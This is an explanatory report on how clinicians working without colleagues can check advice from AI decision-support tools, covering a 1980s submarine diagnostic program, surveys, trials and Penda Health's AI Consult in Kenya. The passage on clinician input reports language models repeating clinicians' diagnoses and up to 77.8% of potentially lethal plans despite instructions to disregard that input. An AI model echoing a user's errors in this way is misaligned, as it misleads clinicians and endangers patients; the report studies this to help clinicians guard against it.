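# Safety practices for clinicians who use AI decision support without peer consultation

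## Working alone with AI decision support

AI decision support is software that suggests possible diagnoses, tests to order, and drugs and doses to prescribe for a particular patient. Most of it now runs on large language models (LLMs, or "models" for short), which are AI systems that are trained on text and can answer questions written in ordinary language. Some clinicians use a general chatbot such as ChatGPT. Others use products made for medicine, and the Miami Herald has reported on competition between several of these, including OpenEvidence, OpenAI's ChatGPT for Clinicians, and a chatbot version of the electronic reference UpToDate.

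Peer consultation means asking another clinician about a case before acting on it. In a hospital, a doctor who doubts an AI suggestion can ask a colleague nearby, which is so routine that it is easy to overlook as a safety measure. An isolated practitioner is a clinician who must make a decision before a colleague is available. The software may be their only source of a second opinion, and nobody else is there to notice if it is wrong.

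### Degrees of isolation

Time matters more than distance in that definition. The only doctor in a village practice, like a therapist in solo practice, can usually reach a colleague within hours. That is soon enough for a medication review but not for chest pain at closing time, so the village doctor has to make that decision alone.

Other clinicians have a colleague to consult, but only over an unreliable connection. A clinical officer (a clinician who diagnoses and treats without a medical degree) in a one-room Kenyan clinic may work this way, and so do many rural practices in rich countries. Huang, Williams and Helle (2025), in *Artificial intelligence in rural health care*, a policy paper for the US National Rural Health Association, list poor broadband, outdated hardware and too few IT staff among the obstacles to AI in rural America. They add that poor access can lead people to use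 consumer-grade AI, which gives unvalidated advice and protects private data poorly. A weak connection can also cut off a chatbot that runs in a distant data centre, so the clinician may lose the software and the video call to the specialist at the same time.

A ship's medic may have no one to consult for days. Submarines are the extreme case, because contact with the shore depends on the mission as well as the equipment.

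### What a colleague supplies

A colleague does several jobs at once, and software can take over only some of them.

Knowledge is the easiest part of peer consultation for an AI model to replace. A model can bring up a rare disease, a drug interaction or the outline of a guideline at any hour. It can get any of these wrong, but it at least offers the kind of knowledge the clinician lacks.

A colleague also challenges the framing of a case. A good colleague who hears about "another migraine" asks why it has to be a migraine. A model can do some of this when the clinician asks for alternatives, but the clinician's question usually contains the framing already. A doctor who asks a model for the best migraine treatment for a woman of 58 may well get a competent answer about migraine treatment, when the useful answer would have been about new headaches at that age.

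Unlike a colleague, the software cannot take a fresh look at the patient. A colleague can press on the abdomen and notice grey skin or a husband who answers every question. The model receives only what the clinician noticed and thought worth entering. Photographs and ECGs add some information, but someone still has to decide to take them. If the clinician missed a rigid abdomen during the examination, the model's medical knowledge cannot make up for the missing finding.

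A chatbot doesn't share responsibility for its advice either. A colleague who gives advice risks some of their own reputation, so they have a reason to be careful. A colleague can also give feedback later. They may see the patient the following week, or hear from the hospital, and mention that the man with indigestion turned out to have had a heart attack. A chatbot ordinarily has no information about the outcome unless the clinician enters it. A clinician working alone therefore loses a correction to her own judgement and a way to find out which of her questions the software answers badly.

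### A precedent on submarines

More than forty years ago, the US Navy tried using a computer in place of a consultant. The only medical care aboard a nuclear submarine came from a hospital corpsman, a Navy medic with intensive classroom training but little clinical experience, who had no X-ray or ECG. Evacuating a patient could end the mission, and the helicopter transfer could kill the patient. Abdominal pain was the most common reason to consider evacuation.

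In *An Evaluation of a Computer Based Medical Diagnostic/Information System for Nuclear Submarines*, Ryack, Henderson and colleagues (1979) described a "surrogate medical consultant" for submarine corpsmen, adapted from a program that F. T. de Dombal had developed at the University of Leeds. The corpsman took a history, examined the patient and filled in a data sheet. From those entries, the program used Bayes' rule to calculate the probability of each of eight conditions, starting with how common each condition was and adjusting for each finding. One of the eight was "non-specific abdominal pain", a catch-all for illnesses that did not require evacuation.

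The program had scored between 81% and 91% when de Dombal used it. In the emergency room of a naval hospital in San Diego, where student corpsmen collected the data, it was right in 61.6% of 133 cases, compared with 73.7% for the physicians. If these patients had been at sea and the diagnosis alone had determined who was evacuated, the program would have evacuated 18.0% of them needlessly and kept 5.3% aboard who needed a hospital, compared with 10.3% and 0.6% for the physicians. Ryack and colleagues pointed to differences between the Leeds patients and their own, and suspected that the inexperienced corpsmen had not elicited and recorded the findings properly. If they were right about the corpsmen, a colleague who examined the patients again could have corrected the findings.

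Corpsmen working without the program at a clinic in Virginia scored much higher, with 83.3% of 42 cases correct, but they would have scored about the same by calling every pain non-specific. Among patients with a specific disease, such as appendicitis, they were right in 28.6% of cases (two of seven patients, judging by the percentages), compared with 61.3% for the program in San Diego. The comparison is loose because the patients were different and the numbers very small, but it suggests that the program was useful where a missed diagnosis was most dangerous.

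Sea trials of a computer program for diagnosing acute abdominal pain began in July 1982 on about a hundred submarines. Half had the program, and half had only the data sheet and a manual. Osborne (1983), in *Computer-Assisted Diagnosis Program for Acute Abdominal Pain*, reported that the laboratory received 30 cases in the first fifteen months. Corpsmen had left 80–90% of cases unreported, largely because of the paperwork and worry about what the Navy would do with the information. Osborne doubted that the trial would ever validate the program.

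In his case list, on boats that had the program, it agreed with the corpsman's initial diagnosis in 17 of 18 documented cases, and several corpsmen said they found this reassuring. Five of those 17 shared diagnoses were wrong. In three of the five, the true illness (a urinary infection, a bleeding ulcer, ulcerative colitis) was not among the specific diagnoses the program could give. The corpsman and the program were working from the same examination, so their agreement was much weaker evidence than agreement between two people who had each seen the patient. One case favors the program. A corpsman without it evacuated a man for suspected appendicitis, and when the laboratory later ran the patient's data sheet, the program correctly returned non-specific pain.

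Everyone who used the paper data sheet found it helpful, and in one case it improved a consultation. A corpsman copied its terms into a radio message to shore, and the description was complete enough for the squadron's medical officer to recommend evacuation.

### Errors and checks

Two of Osborne's cases show the two ways in which advice can go wrong. An error of commission is a wrong action that someone recommends or takes. In one case the corpsman and the program both settled on appendicitis, the boat evacuated the crewman, and surgeons ashore removed a normal appendix. (The surgeons had evidently reached the same conclusion, so the program hardly deserves all the blame.)

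An error of omission is a failure to take a needed action. Another crewman was vomiting blood, and the program classified his case as non-specific pain, a category that by definition needed no evacuation. Keeping him aboard on that basis would have been an error of omission. The corpsman agreed that the abdomen itself seemed benign, but he took the blood seriously and recommended evacuation. The man had a bleeding ulcer and needed a transfusion of several units. Recommending evacuation was a form of escalation, which means moving a case beyond routine care through an urgent test, a remote consultation, a referral or a transfer.

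Verification means checking an AI output against something other than that output before acting on it. A doctor who gets a child's antibiotic dose from a chatbot can verify it by looking it up in a formulary before writing the prescription, but not by asking the chatbot whether it is sure.

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's advice with less scrutiny than it deserves. Suppose a doctor reads in an AI tool's advice that a patient's calf pain is probably a muscle strain, so she doesn't measure the swollen leg as she otherwise would, even though the advice didn't include skipping it. Researchers have tested for this bias in trials. It is a particular concern for clinicians working alone, because no colleague will ask whether they made the measurement.

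### How many clinicians ask an AI system

There is no single figure for how many clinicians use AI as a second opinion, because every survey words the question differently. *Generative artificial intelligence adoption and the future of the primary care profession* (Blease, Garcia Sanchez and colleagues, 2026) reports a January 2026 survey of 1,004 British general practitioners. Just over half (52%) used generative AI in clinical practice, about double the share a year earlier. They used it mainly for letters and notes. Among users, 28% asked it for differential diagnoses (lists of conditions that could explain the symptoms) and 27% for treatment options, or about one in seven of all respondents in each case.

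In the United States, the American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026) found that 17% of physicians used AI for assistive diagnosis, up from 12% in 2024, and 39% used it to summarise research and standards of care. Companies with products to sell tend to report higher use. *Survey* (2026), from epocrates, which makes a clinical reference app, found that 44% of 519 clinicians used AI for decision support. *Clinician of the Future 2026* (2026), a global survey by the publisher Elsevier, found that 49% of clinicians use AI for work. Of those users, 34% use clinical-specific tools frequently or always, up from 22% in 2025. Fierce Healthcare's *Docs more burned out, skeptical of AI than nurses, survey report finds* reports that doctors use such tools mainly for clinical decisions and second opinions on complex cases, but gives no percentage for second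 opinions alone.

British data are mixed on whether isolation leads doctors to use AI. Among GPs who used it, 47% of locums (doctors who fill in temporarily at practices) asked it for differential diagnoses, compared with 21% of the partners who own practices. That fits the idea that people without familiar colleagues ask AI instead. But GPs in the smallest practices, those with up to 5,000 patients, used AI least, and 68% of them didn't use it at all. Older doctors also used it less, and Blease and colleagues could not separate age from practice size because they had only aggregate figures from a convenience sample.

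### The Heidelberg interviews

The closest study of this question, *Artificial intelligence and clinical reasoning* (Dreher, Sauer and colleagues, 2026), comes from University Hospital Heidelberg. Between March and June 2026, the researchers interviewed 17 doctors training in general practice, for 38 minutes on average, and they published the results that November. All 17 doctors used AI: eight daily, seven several times a week, one weekly and one less often. They mostly used ChatGPT and the AI features of Amboss, a German medical reference, predominantly on personal devices and with free applications. Seven of their practices had no AI built into their own systems. Much of this use therefore took place where no employer had chosen the tool or could see the answers.

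Fourteen trainees used AI for ideas, typically diagnoses they had not thought of. Nine used it to check an assessment they had already made, seeking the reassurance a supervising doctor would otherwise give. One of the nine said that working alone makes you more inclined to ask AI, whereas in the hospital "you just call the senior physician".

Seven trainees thought that AI is both more useful and more tempting to accept uncritically in general practice, because GPs see a huge range of problems and often have no colleague to ask on the spot. One called GPs "lone wolves" and said that the temptation is greatest when you don't know the answer yourself and can't talk it over. If they are right, the more a GP needs help from AI, the harder it is to judge that help.

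Twelve trainees had encountered fabricated or contradictory output, and twelve compared the AI's answers with guidelines or standard references. Nine relied on their own medical knowledge to catch mistakes, which works only for mistakes they know enough to recognize. Six asked the AI follow-up questions about its answers. Eleven said that AI reduced their uncertainty, but nine warned of false security, much like the comfort the corpsmen took in a program that made the same mistakes they did. One trainee noted that a leading question tends to produce an answer that confirms the doctor's first idea. Six still took uncertain cases to colleagues or trainers.

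The seventeen interviews by Dreher and colleagues can show that a temptation exists and how it feels, but not how common it is or whether anyone came to harm. It came up in seven interviews, which is not an estimate of prevalence. The researchers recruited volunteers through training seminars in one German state, found no non-users, and warn that participants may have given socially desirable answers. Fourteen trainees insisted that the decision stays with the doctor, and only three admitted that an output had come close to swaying them strongly. As trainees, they also had supervisors. A doctor who has run a practice alone for thirty years knows more but has less backup, and it isn't obvious which difference matters more.

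### Where the safeguard should lie

People who expect clinicians working alone to keep using AI decision support disagree about how to protect patients when its advice is wrong. Some would rely on the clinician's own checks, such as forming a judgement before asking the AI and verifying its answer afterwards. Others doubt that a tired person working alone will keep that up, and want the checks built into the software and the clinic's routine. A third group thinks only another person can do a colleague's job, so another clinician must be reachable, if only by telephone. A fourth group thinks clinicians should rely on the AI wherever it performs better than they do, because overruling good advice also harms patients.

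## The clinician's own checks as the main safeguard

The best argument for relying mainly on the clinician's own checks is that only the clinician examines the patient. The submarine corpsman who overruled the program about the man vomiting blood was at the bedside. The clinician is also the last person to act before the patient swallows the tablet, so a check at that point can catch a mistake from either a chatbot or her own memory.

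Her checks also need very little equipment. A printed formulary (a reference book of drugs and doses) and a calculator work at sea or in a power cut. They also work with any chatbot, which matters when doctors use free apps on their own phones, as most of the Heidelberg trainees did, because a clinic can't easily build safeguards into software it didn't choose.

Defenders of this view add that clinicians answer for the outcome and so have a reason to be careful. Liu and Wu tested this in *Impact of Responsibility Allocation Structures on Diagnostic Quality in AI-Assisted Diagnosis* with 96 hospital physicians from a Chinese research platform. Each physician diagnosed ten written cases, saw advice from GPT-5.2, and could then change the diagnosis. Physicians who read that they bore full responsibility got 59.6% right, compared with 59.2% in the control group. Another group, reminded of their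 responsibility when their diagnosis differed from the AI's, got 71.7% right. Each group had only 24 physicians, but the results suggest that a general awareness of accountability does little, and that accountability helps more when it prompts a check at a particular moment.

A clinician working alone therefore needs a definite routine. The one below has six steps, and nobody seems to have tested them all together. *Sycophancy in Large Language Models in Oral and Maxillofacial Radiology* proposes several of them, including separate preliminary judgements and an outside source for high-stakes decisions, but only as hypotheses.

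### Decide before reading the AI's answer

The clinician writes down her leading diagnosis, one or two alternatives, and her plan. One line in the notes is enough, and "I don't know" is a useful entry.

This step helps a doctor notice when the AI has changed her mind. A doctor who suspected a blood clot may read the AI's suggestion of "muscle strain" and stop considering a clot without noticing. With her note in front of her, she can see the disagreement, which is a good reason to look again. The step doesn't catch errors that she and the AI share, such as the five wrong diagnoses on which the corpsmen and their program agreed.

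In *Who Goes First?*, Fogliato, Wilson and Fisher (2022) had 19 veterinary radiologists read X-rays with an AI tool. The tool showed its findings either at the start or after the radiologist had made a provisional decision. Radiologists who made a provisional decision first found the AI's advice less useful.

For language models, the main evidence on order is a 2026 randomized trial, *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*. Everett, Bunning and colleagues gave 70 American physicians an hour to work through up to six written cases. Twenty-seven saw the analysis from a customized version of GPT-4 before giving their own. The other 43 answered first, using ordinary references, then pasted the case and their answers into the system, read its analysis, and kept or revised their answers.

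Physicians who saw the AI's analysis first scored 85%, and those who decided first scored 82%. The second group's original answers, which served as the comparison without AI, scored 75%. The three-point gap between the groups could easily be chance (the 95% confidence interval runs from −1.7 to 7.6 points), and the trial was only large enough to detect a gap of about ten points. However, the physicians who saw the AI first did 8.9% better on the final diagnosis and next steps, a statistically significant difference.

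So the trial does not show that deciding first produces better answers, and on the decisions that matter most it suggests the opposite. One possible reason is that the physicians gave the system their own answers, and a system that repeats those answers adds little as a second opinion. In a sample of 58 cases, the AI's list contained all three of the clinician's diagnoses 48% of the time when the clinician had gone first, compared with 3% when the AI had. This happened despite explicit instructions to the system to disregard the clinician's input.

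Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026), in *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, measured how a clinician's notes changed the diagnoses listed by 21 configurations of eight models, using 61 published cases. When the notes came from a clinician who had missed the true diagnosis, the models listed it less often, by 5.4 percentage points on average and 29.8 points for GPT-4o. Gemini 3 Pro hardly changed. Notes from an expert made the models list the true diagnosis more often, by 20.4 points on average, partly because the models copied the expert's correct answer, which would have told the expert nothing new.

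Models can also repeat a clinician's bad plans. When the clinician's notes included next steps that could have killed the patient, GPT-4o repeated 77.8% of them and Gemini 3 Pro, at its highest reasoning setting, repeated 11.1%. Clinicians should therefore leave their written diagnosis out of the first prompt. A clinician who wants the AI to criticize her diagnosis can add it in a later message and say that she is unsure, since Lopez and colleagues found that signalling uncertainty recovered the accuracy lost to misleading notes. Newer models may need this precaution less, but people using a free app often can't tell which model they are using.

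Deciding first can also make clinicians less willing to change their minds. In interviews for *Towards accurate differential diagnosis with large language models*, clinicians said they tended to stay anchored on their own first list after seeing the AI's. The results were more encouraging in *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy*, where clinicians recorded a diagnosis from ear images before seeing the AI's. They disagreed with the AI in 499 cases. They switched to its diagnosis in 395 of these and were right in 379. They kept their own in the other 104 and were right in 33. Recording a diagnosis first evidently did not stop them from changing it, though that program was also unusually accurate.

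Deciding before consulting the AI is meant to guard against the AI's errors. Everett and colleagues could say little about those errors, because the AI alone averaged 87% and following it was usually a good idea. Even so, among the physicians who decided first, the score for diagnosis and next steps fell in 12 cases after they consulted the AI and rose in 52. The researchers could count the drops only because they had the earlier answers. A clinician who notes her own assessment before consulting the AI can make the same comparison once she learns how the patient fared, which gives her some of the feedback a colleague would have supplied.

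Patients may also prefer that physicians form an independent assessment before looking at the AI's output. In *Effects of Type and Timing of Clinician-Facing AI Support on Patient Trust*, participants' aversion to diagnostic AI disappeared when the physician did this.

### Check the facts that went in

Next, the clinician rereads what she entered, especially the age, weight, allergies, current drugs, pregnancy status and main findings, and checks how the AI's answer restates them. This catches a weight entered in pounds, a forgotten blood thinner, and details the model distorted. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, the AI's answer described a patient as having a fever when the recorded temperature was 99.6°F (37.6°C), below the usual threshold of 100.4°F. A physician caught the mistake by comparing the answer with the case description.

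Reading back the entries can't reveal a finding the clinician never looked for, so it also helps if she asks herself what she has not examined.

### Open the cited source

The clinician opens the guideline or paper behind an important claim and looks for the passage that supports it. She checks that the source exists, that it makes the claim, and that it applies to this patient. An answer about a child, for example, may include advice meant for adults.

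*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) shows why clinicians' own checks are worth doing and how they can go wrong. Forty-six physicians in dermatology answered 16 questions each, saw an AI answer with its sources, judged whether the sources supported it, and could then change their own answer. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They judged only 60.6% of the individual sources to be supportive. The AI was right 92.9% of the time when at least one source supported its answer and 65.8% when none did, so a lack of supporting sources is a warning that the answer may be wrong.

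But a wrong answer is more persuasive when a source seems to support it. In 48 decisions, the physician had started with the right answer and the AI had given a wrong one. Physicians kept their own answer in 23 of 25 decisions when no source seemed to support the AI, but in only 8 of 23 when one did. The difference is large, though the sample is small. Opening the source is a good way to catch an invented or irrelevant citation, but it can make an error more likely when a real passage fits the wrong diagnosis.

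### Recompute the dose and check for interactions

For a weight-based dose, the clinician takes the rule from a formulary or guideline, multiplies it by the patient's weight, and converts the result into tablets or millilitres. She checks whether the rule is per dose or per day, and whether there is a maximum. Then she checks for interactions between the new drug and everything else the patient takes.

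This step catches misplaced decimal points, confused units and known interactions, but it misses drugs the patient didn't mention and correct doses of the wrong drug.

### Look for a finding that would prove the advice wrong

If the AI attributes calf pain to a muscle strain, the doctor can test that diagnosis by measuring both calves, which should be about the same size if it is correct. She can ask the AI which findings would count against its answer, but she should think of at least one herself, because a model that has missed a disease may also miss the sign that points to it.

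Software can produce treatment plans that state when they should change. *An auditable conditional-strategy framework for open-ended decision-making in complex lung cancer* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) evaluates a system that lists treatment options and the results that should make a doctor switch between them. Plans that 250 physicians wrote for difficult cases scored 53.4 out of 100 without help, 61.1 with a search of the same reference material, and 66.3 with the system. The plans improved most in naming alternatives and the conditions for choosing them. Several co-authors work for a company named Medlinker, and the scores measured the written plans rather than patient outcomes, so the study supports this way of writing plans but does not prove that it makes care safer.

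This step can miss an illness early on, because the sign that would identify it may not have appeared yet. A patient with a normal examination on Monday can still have appendicitis on Tuesday.

### Compare the plan with a list of conditions not to miss

The last step uses a short printed list, arranged by symptom, of diseases that are dangerous and treatable. For a new headache in a woman of 58, the list should include giant cell arteritis, an inflammation of the arteries that can cause blindness. The doctor who asked only about migraine treatment would find it there even if the chatbot never mentioned it. For each condition, the clinician decides whether the examination has already made it unlikely or she needs to do more.

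A list can be incomplete, and it can lead a nervous clinician to order far too many tests. It also has to come from a source other than the AI's answer, or it will have the same gaps.

### Why some errors are easier to catch

With most errors of commission, the suspicious item is on the screen, so the clinician knows what to look up. She can check a dose against the dosing rule and get a definite answer, or open the document that a doubtful citation refers to.

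An error of omission leaves nothing on the screen to look up. A plan can lack the one test the patient needs even when every sentence in it is true, and reading it more carefully won't help. To find the gap, the clinician has to compare the plan with something outside it, such as her own earlier note, a list, or a finding that doesn't fit. This seriously limits checking by one person, because omissions account for a large share of the severe errors in models' advice. The easy checks can add to the danger if a clinician confirms the dose and the citation and then feels that she has checked the whole plan.

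### A child with a fever

Suppose a clinical officer in a one-room clinic in a part of Kenya where malaria is common sees a four-year-old with a fever and a three-day cough. The child weighs 16 kg and breathes 48 times a minute, which is fast for that age, but is drinking and alert. The officer writes "pneumonia, amoxicillin" in the notes and then asks a chatbot for a plan without mentioning the diagnosis.

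The chatbot also suggests pneumonia. It recommends five days of amoxicillin at 40 mg per kg per day in two doses, which it calculates as 320 mg twice a day. It also recommends paracetamol and advice to return if the child gets worse.

The two diagnoses match, so the written note raises no alarm. The officer reads back the age, weight and temperature, and they are all correct. Then comes the dose. The World Health Organization's *Integrated Management of Childhood Illness* chart booklet (2014) lists amoxicillin by weight, and a child of 14 to 19 kg takes three 250 mg tablets twice a day. The WHO rule behind that table is at least 40 mg per kg *per dose*:

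- The AI's plan: 40 mg × 16 kg = 640 mg per day, or 320 mg per dose.
- The WHO rule: 40 mg × 16 kg = 640 mg per dose, or 1,280 mg per day.
- The WHO tablets: 3 × 250 mg = 750 mg per dose, or about 47 mg per kg.

The chatbot's dose is half of what it should be. Its multiplication is faultless, so asking it to check the arithmetic would not have helped. The officer needed the rule from outside, and finding it took about a minute. (A current national guideline takes priority over the WHO booklet if the two differ.)

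The plan's more serious fault is that it omits a malaria test. The same booklet includes an instruction to test every child with a fever where the malaria risk is high, but it is in the section on assessing fever, and the officer has been reading the dose table. The officer could correct the amoxicillin and still send the child home with untreated malaria, which can kill a small child within days.

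Two of the remaining steps could catch the omission. Asking what would prove the plan wrong might lead the officer to test for malaria, since a positive result would show that pneumonia is not the whole explanation. But this works only if the officer thinks of malaria. A printed list for fever in children is more reliable because it would include malaria. The rapid test needs a drop of blood and takes about 15 minutes, so the officer can see the next patient while the child waits. If the test is positive, the child needs treatment for malaria as well as the amoxicillin.

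### Ask for reasoning that can be checked

The clinician can also make an answer easier to check by asking for it in a different form. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (2026), Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues had 101 American radiologists each diagnose 20 cases with images. They randomly assigned the radiologists to work without AI or with one of three kinds of answer from GPT-4: a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a list of five possible diagnoses with a short justification for each, or a single diagnosis explained step by step.

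Compared with no AI, the step-by-step explanation raised accuracy by 12.2 percentage points. The diagnosis alone raised it by 5.0 points and the list by 2.5, but either of these smaller gains could have been due to chance.

The list of five diagnoses did the most harm when its first choice was wrong. Radiologists followed that wrong choice in 63.3% of cases when the explanation was correct and in 80.0% when the explanation was also wrong. They followed a wrong step-by-step answer in 30.4% of cases. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that five named options can look like a complete set, so doctors stop thinking of others. If so, a clinician who asks a chatbot for a list of diagnoses should be especially careful to write her own list before asking.

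It isn't certain that the explanations themselves caused the improvement, because asking GPT-4 to reason step by step also made it more accurate. With step-by-step reasoning, 80% of its diagnoses were correct, compared with 75% for answers without explanations and 65% for the top diagnosis on the list. The step-by-step form had no significant advantage in cases where all three forms were equally right or equally wrong. But that comparison left out many of the cases where the AI's help made a difference, and a separate analysis that adjusted for the AI's correctness still favored step-by-step answers. Asking for the steps takes little effort and is probably useful whether the benefit comes from the explanations or the added accuracy.

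Good explanations can also lead clinicians to accept wrong suggestions, however. AuntMinnie's *Model confidence, reader expertise affect reader-LLM collaboration* reports on a study in which ten readers assessed 100 chest-imaging cases with AI help. Better explanations made readers less likely to reject correct suggestions but also raised the odds of accepting wrong ones (odds ratio 1.71). In one case, four of five readers accepted the AI's well-argued but wrong diagnosis of a chest tumor.

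Readers with more expertise were harder to mislead, which is a problem for a generalist working alone, who asks the AI mostly about the subjects she knows least. Visual explanations can also fail to protect people, as written arguments can. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes a randomized study in which biased AI advice lowered clinicians' accuracy and visual explanations did not remove the effect. A fluent explanation is not evidence that the diagnosis is right, but a step-by-step answer is useful if the clinician compares each step with the patient in front of her.

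### What fits into ten minutes

Clinicians cannot realistically do a full set of checks for every patient in a ten-minute consultation. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, physicians spent an average of 631 seconds on a case when the AI went first and 688 seconds when the physician went first. They had no patient to examine, although they had to write fuller answers than most clinic notes. Even in a paid session with a facilitator, six of the 43 physicians assigned to decide first departed from the procedure on at least one case.

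Clinicians therefore have to reserve some steps for the cases that need them. The times here are rough estimates for a clinician who has the references at hand.

| Step | Rough time | When to do it |
|---|---|---|
| Write down a diagnosis and plan | 30 seconds | Every case |
| Read back the facts | 30 seconds | Every case |
| Compare with the list of conditions not to miss | 30 seconds | Every case |
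| Recompute the dose | 1 minute | Every new prescription |
| Check interactions | 1 minute | Every new drug for a patient who takes others |
| Look for a finding that would prove the advice wrong | 1–3 minutes, plus any test | High-stakes cases |
| Open the cited source | 2–3 minutes | High-stakes cases |

The steps for every case take about a minute and a half, or three and a half minutes if the patient needs a new drug and already takes others. The list belongs among these steps despite the time it takes, because it is the only quick check designed to find omissions. The clinician would write a diagnosis and plan in the notes anyway, so writing them before opening the chatbot mostly changes the order of the work.

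A case is high-stakes if a mistake could kill the patient or cause lasting harm before the next visit. A case should usually count as high-stakes if the patient is pregnant or a very young child, if the drug has a narrow margin between a helpful and a harmful dose, or if the AI's answer seriously disagrees with the clinician's note. All the steps together can take more than nine minutes, which leaves almost no time for the patient. The clinician then has to extend the appointment or ask the patient to wait while she sees someone else.

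## Checks built into the software and the clinic's routine

By her thirtieth patient of the day, a tired clinician will skip steps in a nine-minute routine of checks, especially when she feels sure of herself. If she is confident but wrong, she won't ask for help either. People who want the checks built into the software therefore argue that they should run automatically for every patient and interrupt only when something looks wrong.

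Penda Health is a company with 16 primary care clinics in and around Nairobi, where clinical officers see most patients. In February 2024 Penda added a button called AI Consult to its electronic record. Pressing it sent the clinician's notes to an OpenAI model, which returned comments. Obong'o, Njenga and colleagues (2026) found in *Mixed-methods evaluation of clinician experiences and adoption patterns* that clinicians pressed the button in 21.7% of 258,106 visits over eight months. Use rose from 4% to 47% of visits, but clinicians often didn't press it when a case looked familiar. In January 2025 Penda replaced the button with a version that runs automatically, also called AI Consult.

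### How AI Consult works

*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes an automatic check. The clinician types into the record as usual. Each time she leaves one of five fields (main complaint, clinical notes, tests, diagnosis, drugs), the software sends the model everything she has written so far, without the patient's name. It also sends a fixed set of instructions containing facts about Penda's clinics, a summary of the relevant guidelines, and examples of problems that deserve each of three colors. The model returns a color, a reason and a suggested action, on average in under three seconds.

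| Color | Meaning | What appears | What the clinician must do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green | No concerns | A check mark | Nothing |
| Yellow | Moderate concerns | A ringing bell | Nothing, though she can open the comment |
| Red | A safety-critical problem | A pop-up | View and acknowledge it before continuing |

After acknowledging a red alert, the clinician can change her plan or keep it. If she changes it, the model checks the new version.

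OpenAI's *Pioneering an AI clinical copilot with Penda Health* (2025) describes a patient whom a clinician had diagnosed with bacterial tonsillitis. The patient's blood count also showed low hemoglobin and unusually small red cells, signs of anemia that the diagnosis didn't mention. AI Consult flagged the omission, and the clinician added iron deficiency anemia. The software could catch this error because the blood count was already in the record.

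Penda adapted the tool to Kenya by rewriting its instructions and left the model unchanged. In them, it described local diseases, summarized Kenyan guidelines and its own protocols, and stopped the tool from asking for tests its clinics don't have. It also stopped alerts about missing blood pressure in children, which Penda doesn't routinely measure. One clinician still reported problems with the advice on meningitis, heart attacks and hypertensive emergencies, and asked for the Kenyan guidelines on them.

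### When to interrupt

Alert fatigue occurs when people see so many warnings that they stop reading them. Penda encountered it during testing. An early version of the software showed red alerts for gaps in the patient's history. The gaps were real, but filling them all would have required much longer notes than clinicians there write, so Penda loosened the threshold. A software fault also triggered a new check of half-written notes each time a clinician acknowledged a red alert, which produced a string of pop-ups.

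Penda first tried running the check when the patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy, but by then the clinician had usually explained the plan and found it uncomfortable to take back. The green check mark was useful because without it, clinicians waited in case a warning was coming.

Even after tuning, the software sent clinicians about 155,000 responses over 20,589 visits in Penda's 2025 study, or between seven and eight per visit. At the start of the study, 45% of visits had a red result on the first check of at least one category.

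### The 2025 study

From 30 January to 18 April 2025, Penda gave the tool to a randomly chosen half of the clinicians in each of 15 clinics. For the other half, the model ran without showing its alerts, so the researchers could see which ones would have appeared. Korom and colleagues compared 57 clinicians who had the tool with 49 who didn't. They report 39,849 visits in total, but their two groups add up to 39,579. OpenAI's account gives 20,859 visits for the AI group and the paper gives 20,589, so two swapped digits would explain the 270 visits missing from the sum.

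The researchers then drew a random sample of 5,666 visits. A panel of 108 physicians, 29 of them from Kenya, read the notes without knowing which clinicians had the tool. They scored the history, tests, diagnosis and treatment from 1 to 5, and a score of 1 or 2 counted as a clinically meaningful error.

In the seven weeks from 1 March, clinicians with AI Consult made 16% fewer diagnostic errors (95% confidence interval 6.9% to 24.2%) and 13% fewer treatment errors (6.8% to 18.3%) than those without it. They also made 32% fewer errors in taking the history and 10% fewer in choosing tests. They avoided one diagnostic error for every 18 visits and one treatment error for every 14. These figures imply that the physicians found treatment errors in about 57% of visits without the tool and 49% with it.

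Those rates are very high, and they depend on who is judging. When two physicians rated the same visit, their agreement on whether it contained an error was only fair (a kappa of 0.22 to 0.29, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). They also worked only from the notes and never saw the patients. AI Consult prompts clinicians to write more, and by the end their notes had a median length of 600 characters, compared with 490 in the other group. Some of the improvement, particularly in the history, may therefore reflect better note-writing rather than better care. Visits with AI Consult also took longer, with a median of 16.4 minutes compared with 13.0.

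Patients did not clearly benefit. In follow-up calls, 3.8% of patients in the AI group and 4.3% of the others said they weren't feeling better, a difference that could be due to chance. Penda got no answer from about 60% of patients. A later randomized trial, *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026), found no significant reduction in treatment failures.

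OpenAI had a stake in the result. It paid for the study, advised on the tool's development, selected the physician raters and helped analyze and report the data. Seventeen of the eighteen authors worked for Penda or OpenAI. The raters did not know which group they were rating, which guards against some of the bias this could introduce. The researchers also published their analysis code, but a study by an independent team would have been more convincing.

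AI Consult also used a model that is now old, a version of GPT-4o from August 2024. Penda chose it partly for its speed, because clinicians had usually moved on before a slow answer arrived. A current model would probably catch more, but clinicians might not act on more of what it caught.

Errors were common even when the check mark was green. The physicians found a treatment error in 33.6% of visits where the last treatment check was green, compared with 68.1% where it was red. For diagnosis, the figures were 20.5% and 46.2%. For tests, the color was not a useful guide to errors. The physicians found them in 30.7% of green visits, 32.5% of yellow and 29.4% of red, and these differences could easily be due to chance. A clinician working alone should therefore not take green to mean that she has ordered every test the patient needs.

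### Getting clinicians to act on red alerts

February was a trial run in which clinicians had training but no further encouragement. Diagnostic errors fell by 6.4% and treatment errors by 4.3%, but either drop could have been due to chance. Clinicians with the tool left a red alert unresolved in 35–40% of visits, about the same rate as clinicians who couldn't see the alerts. The system was often slow, and some clinicians wrote up their notes after the patient had gone to collect the drugs, so the advice came too late.

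One of that month's patients, an infant with vomiting, fever and low oxygen, died. AI Consult had produced several red alerts recommending oxygen and another look at the child's breathing. Penda couldn't tell whether the clinician saw them, because the alerts didn't yet appear reliably and the software didn't record acknowledgements. Penda's reviewers thought acting on the alerts might have prevented the death.

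In March Penda began what it calls active deployment, in which a respected clinician at each clinic coached the others. Penda also told clinicians how many of their visits ended with an unresolved red alert and how they ranked among their peers, and it praised those who did well. The share of visits that ended with an unresolved red alert fell to 20%, while it stayed at 40% in the comparison group. The software was also faster by then, so the coaching can't account for the whole difference.

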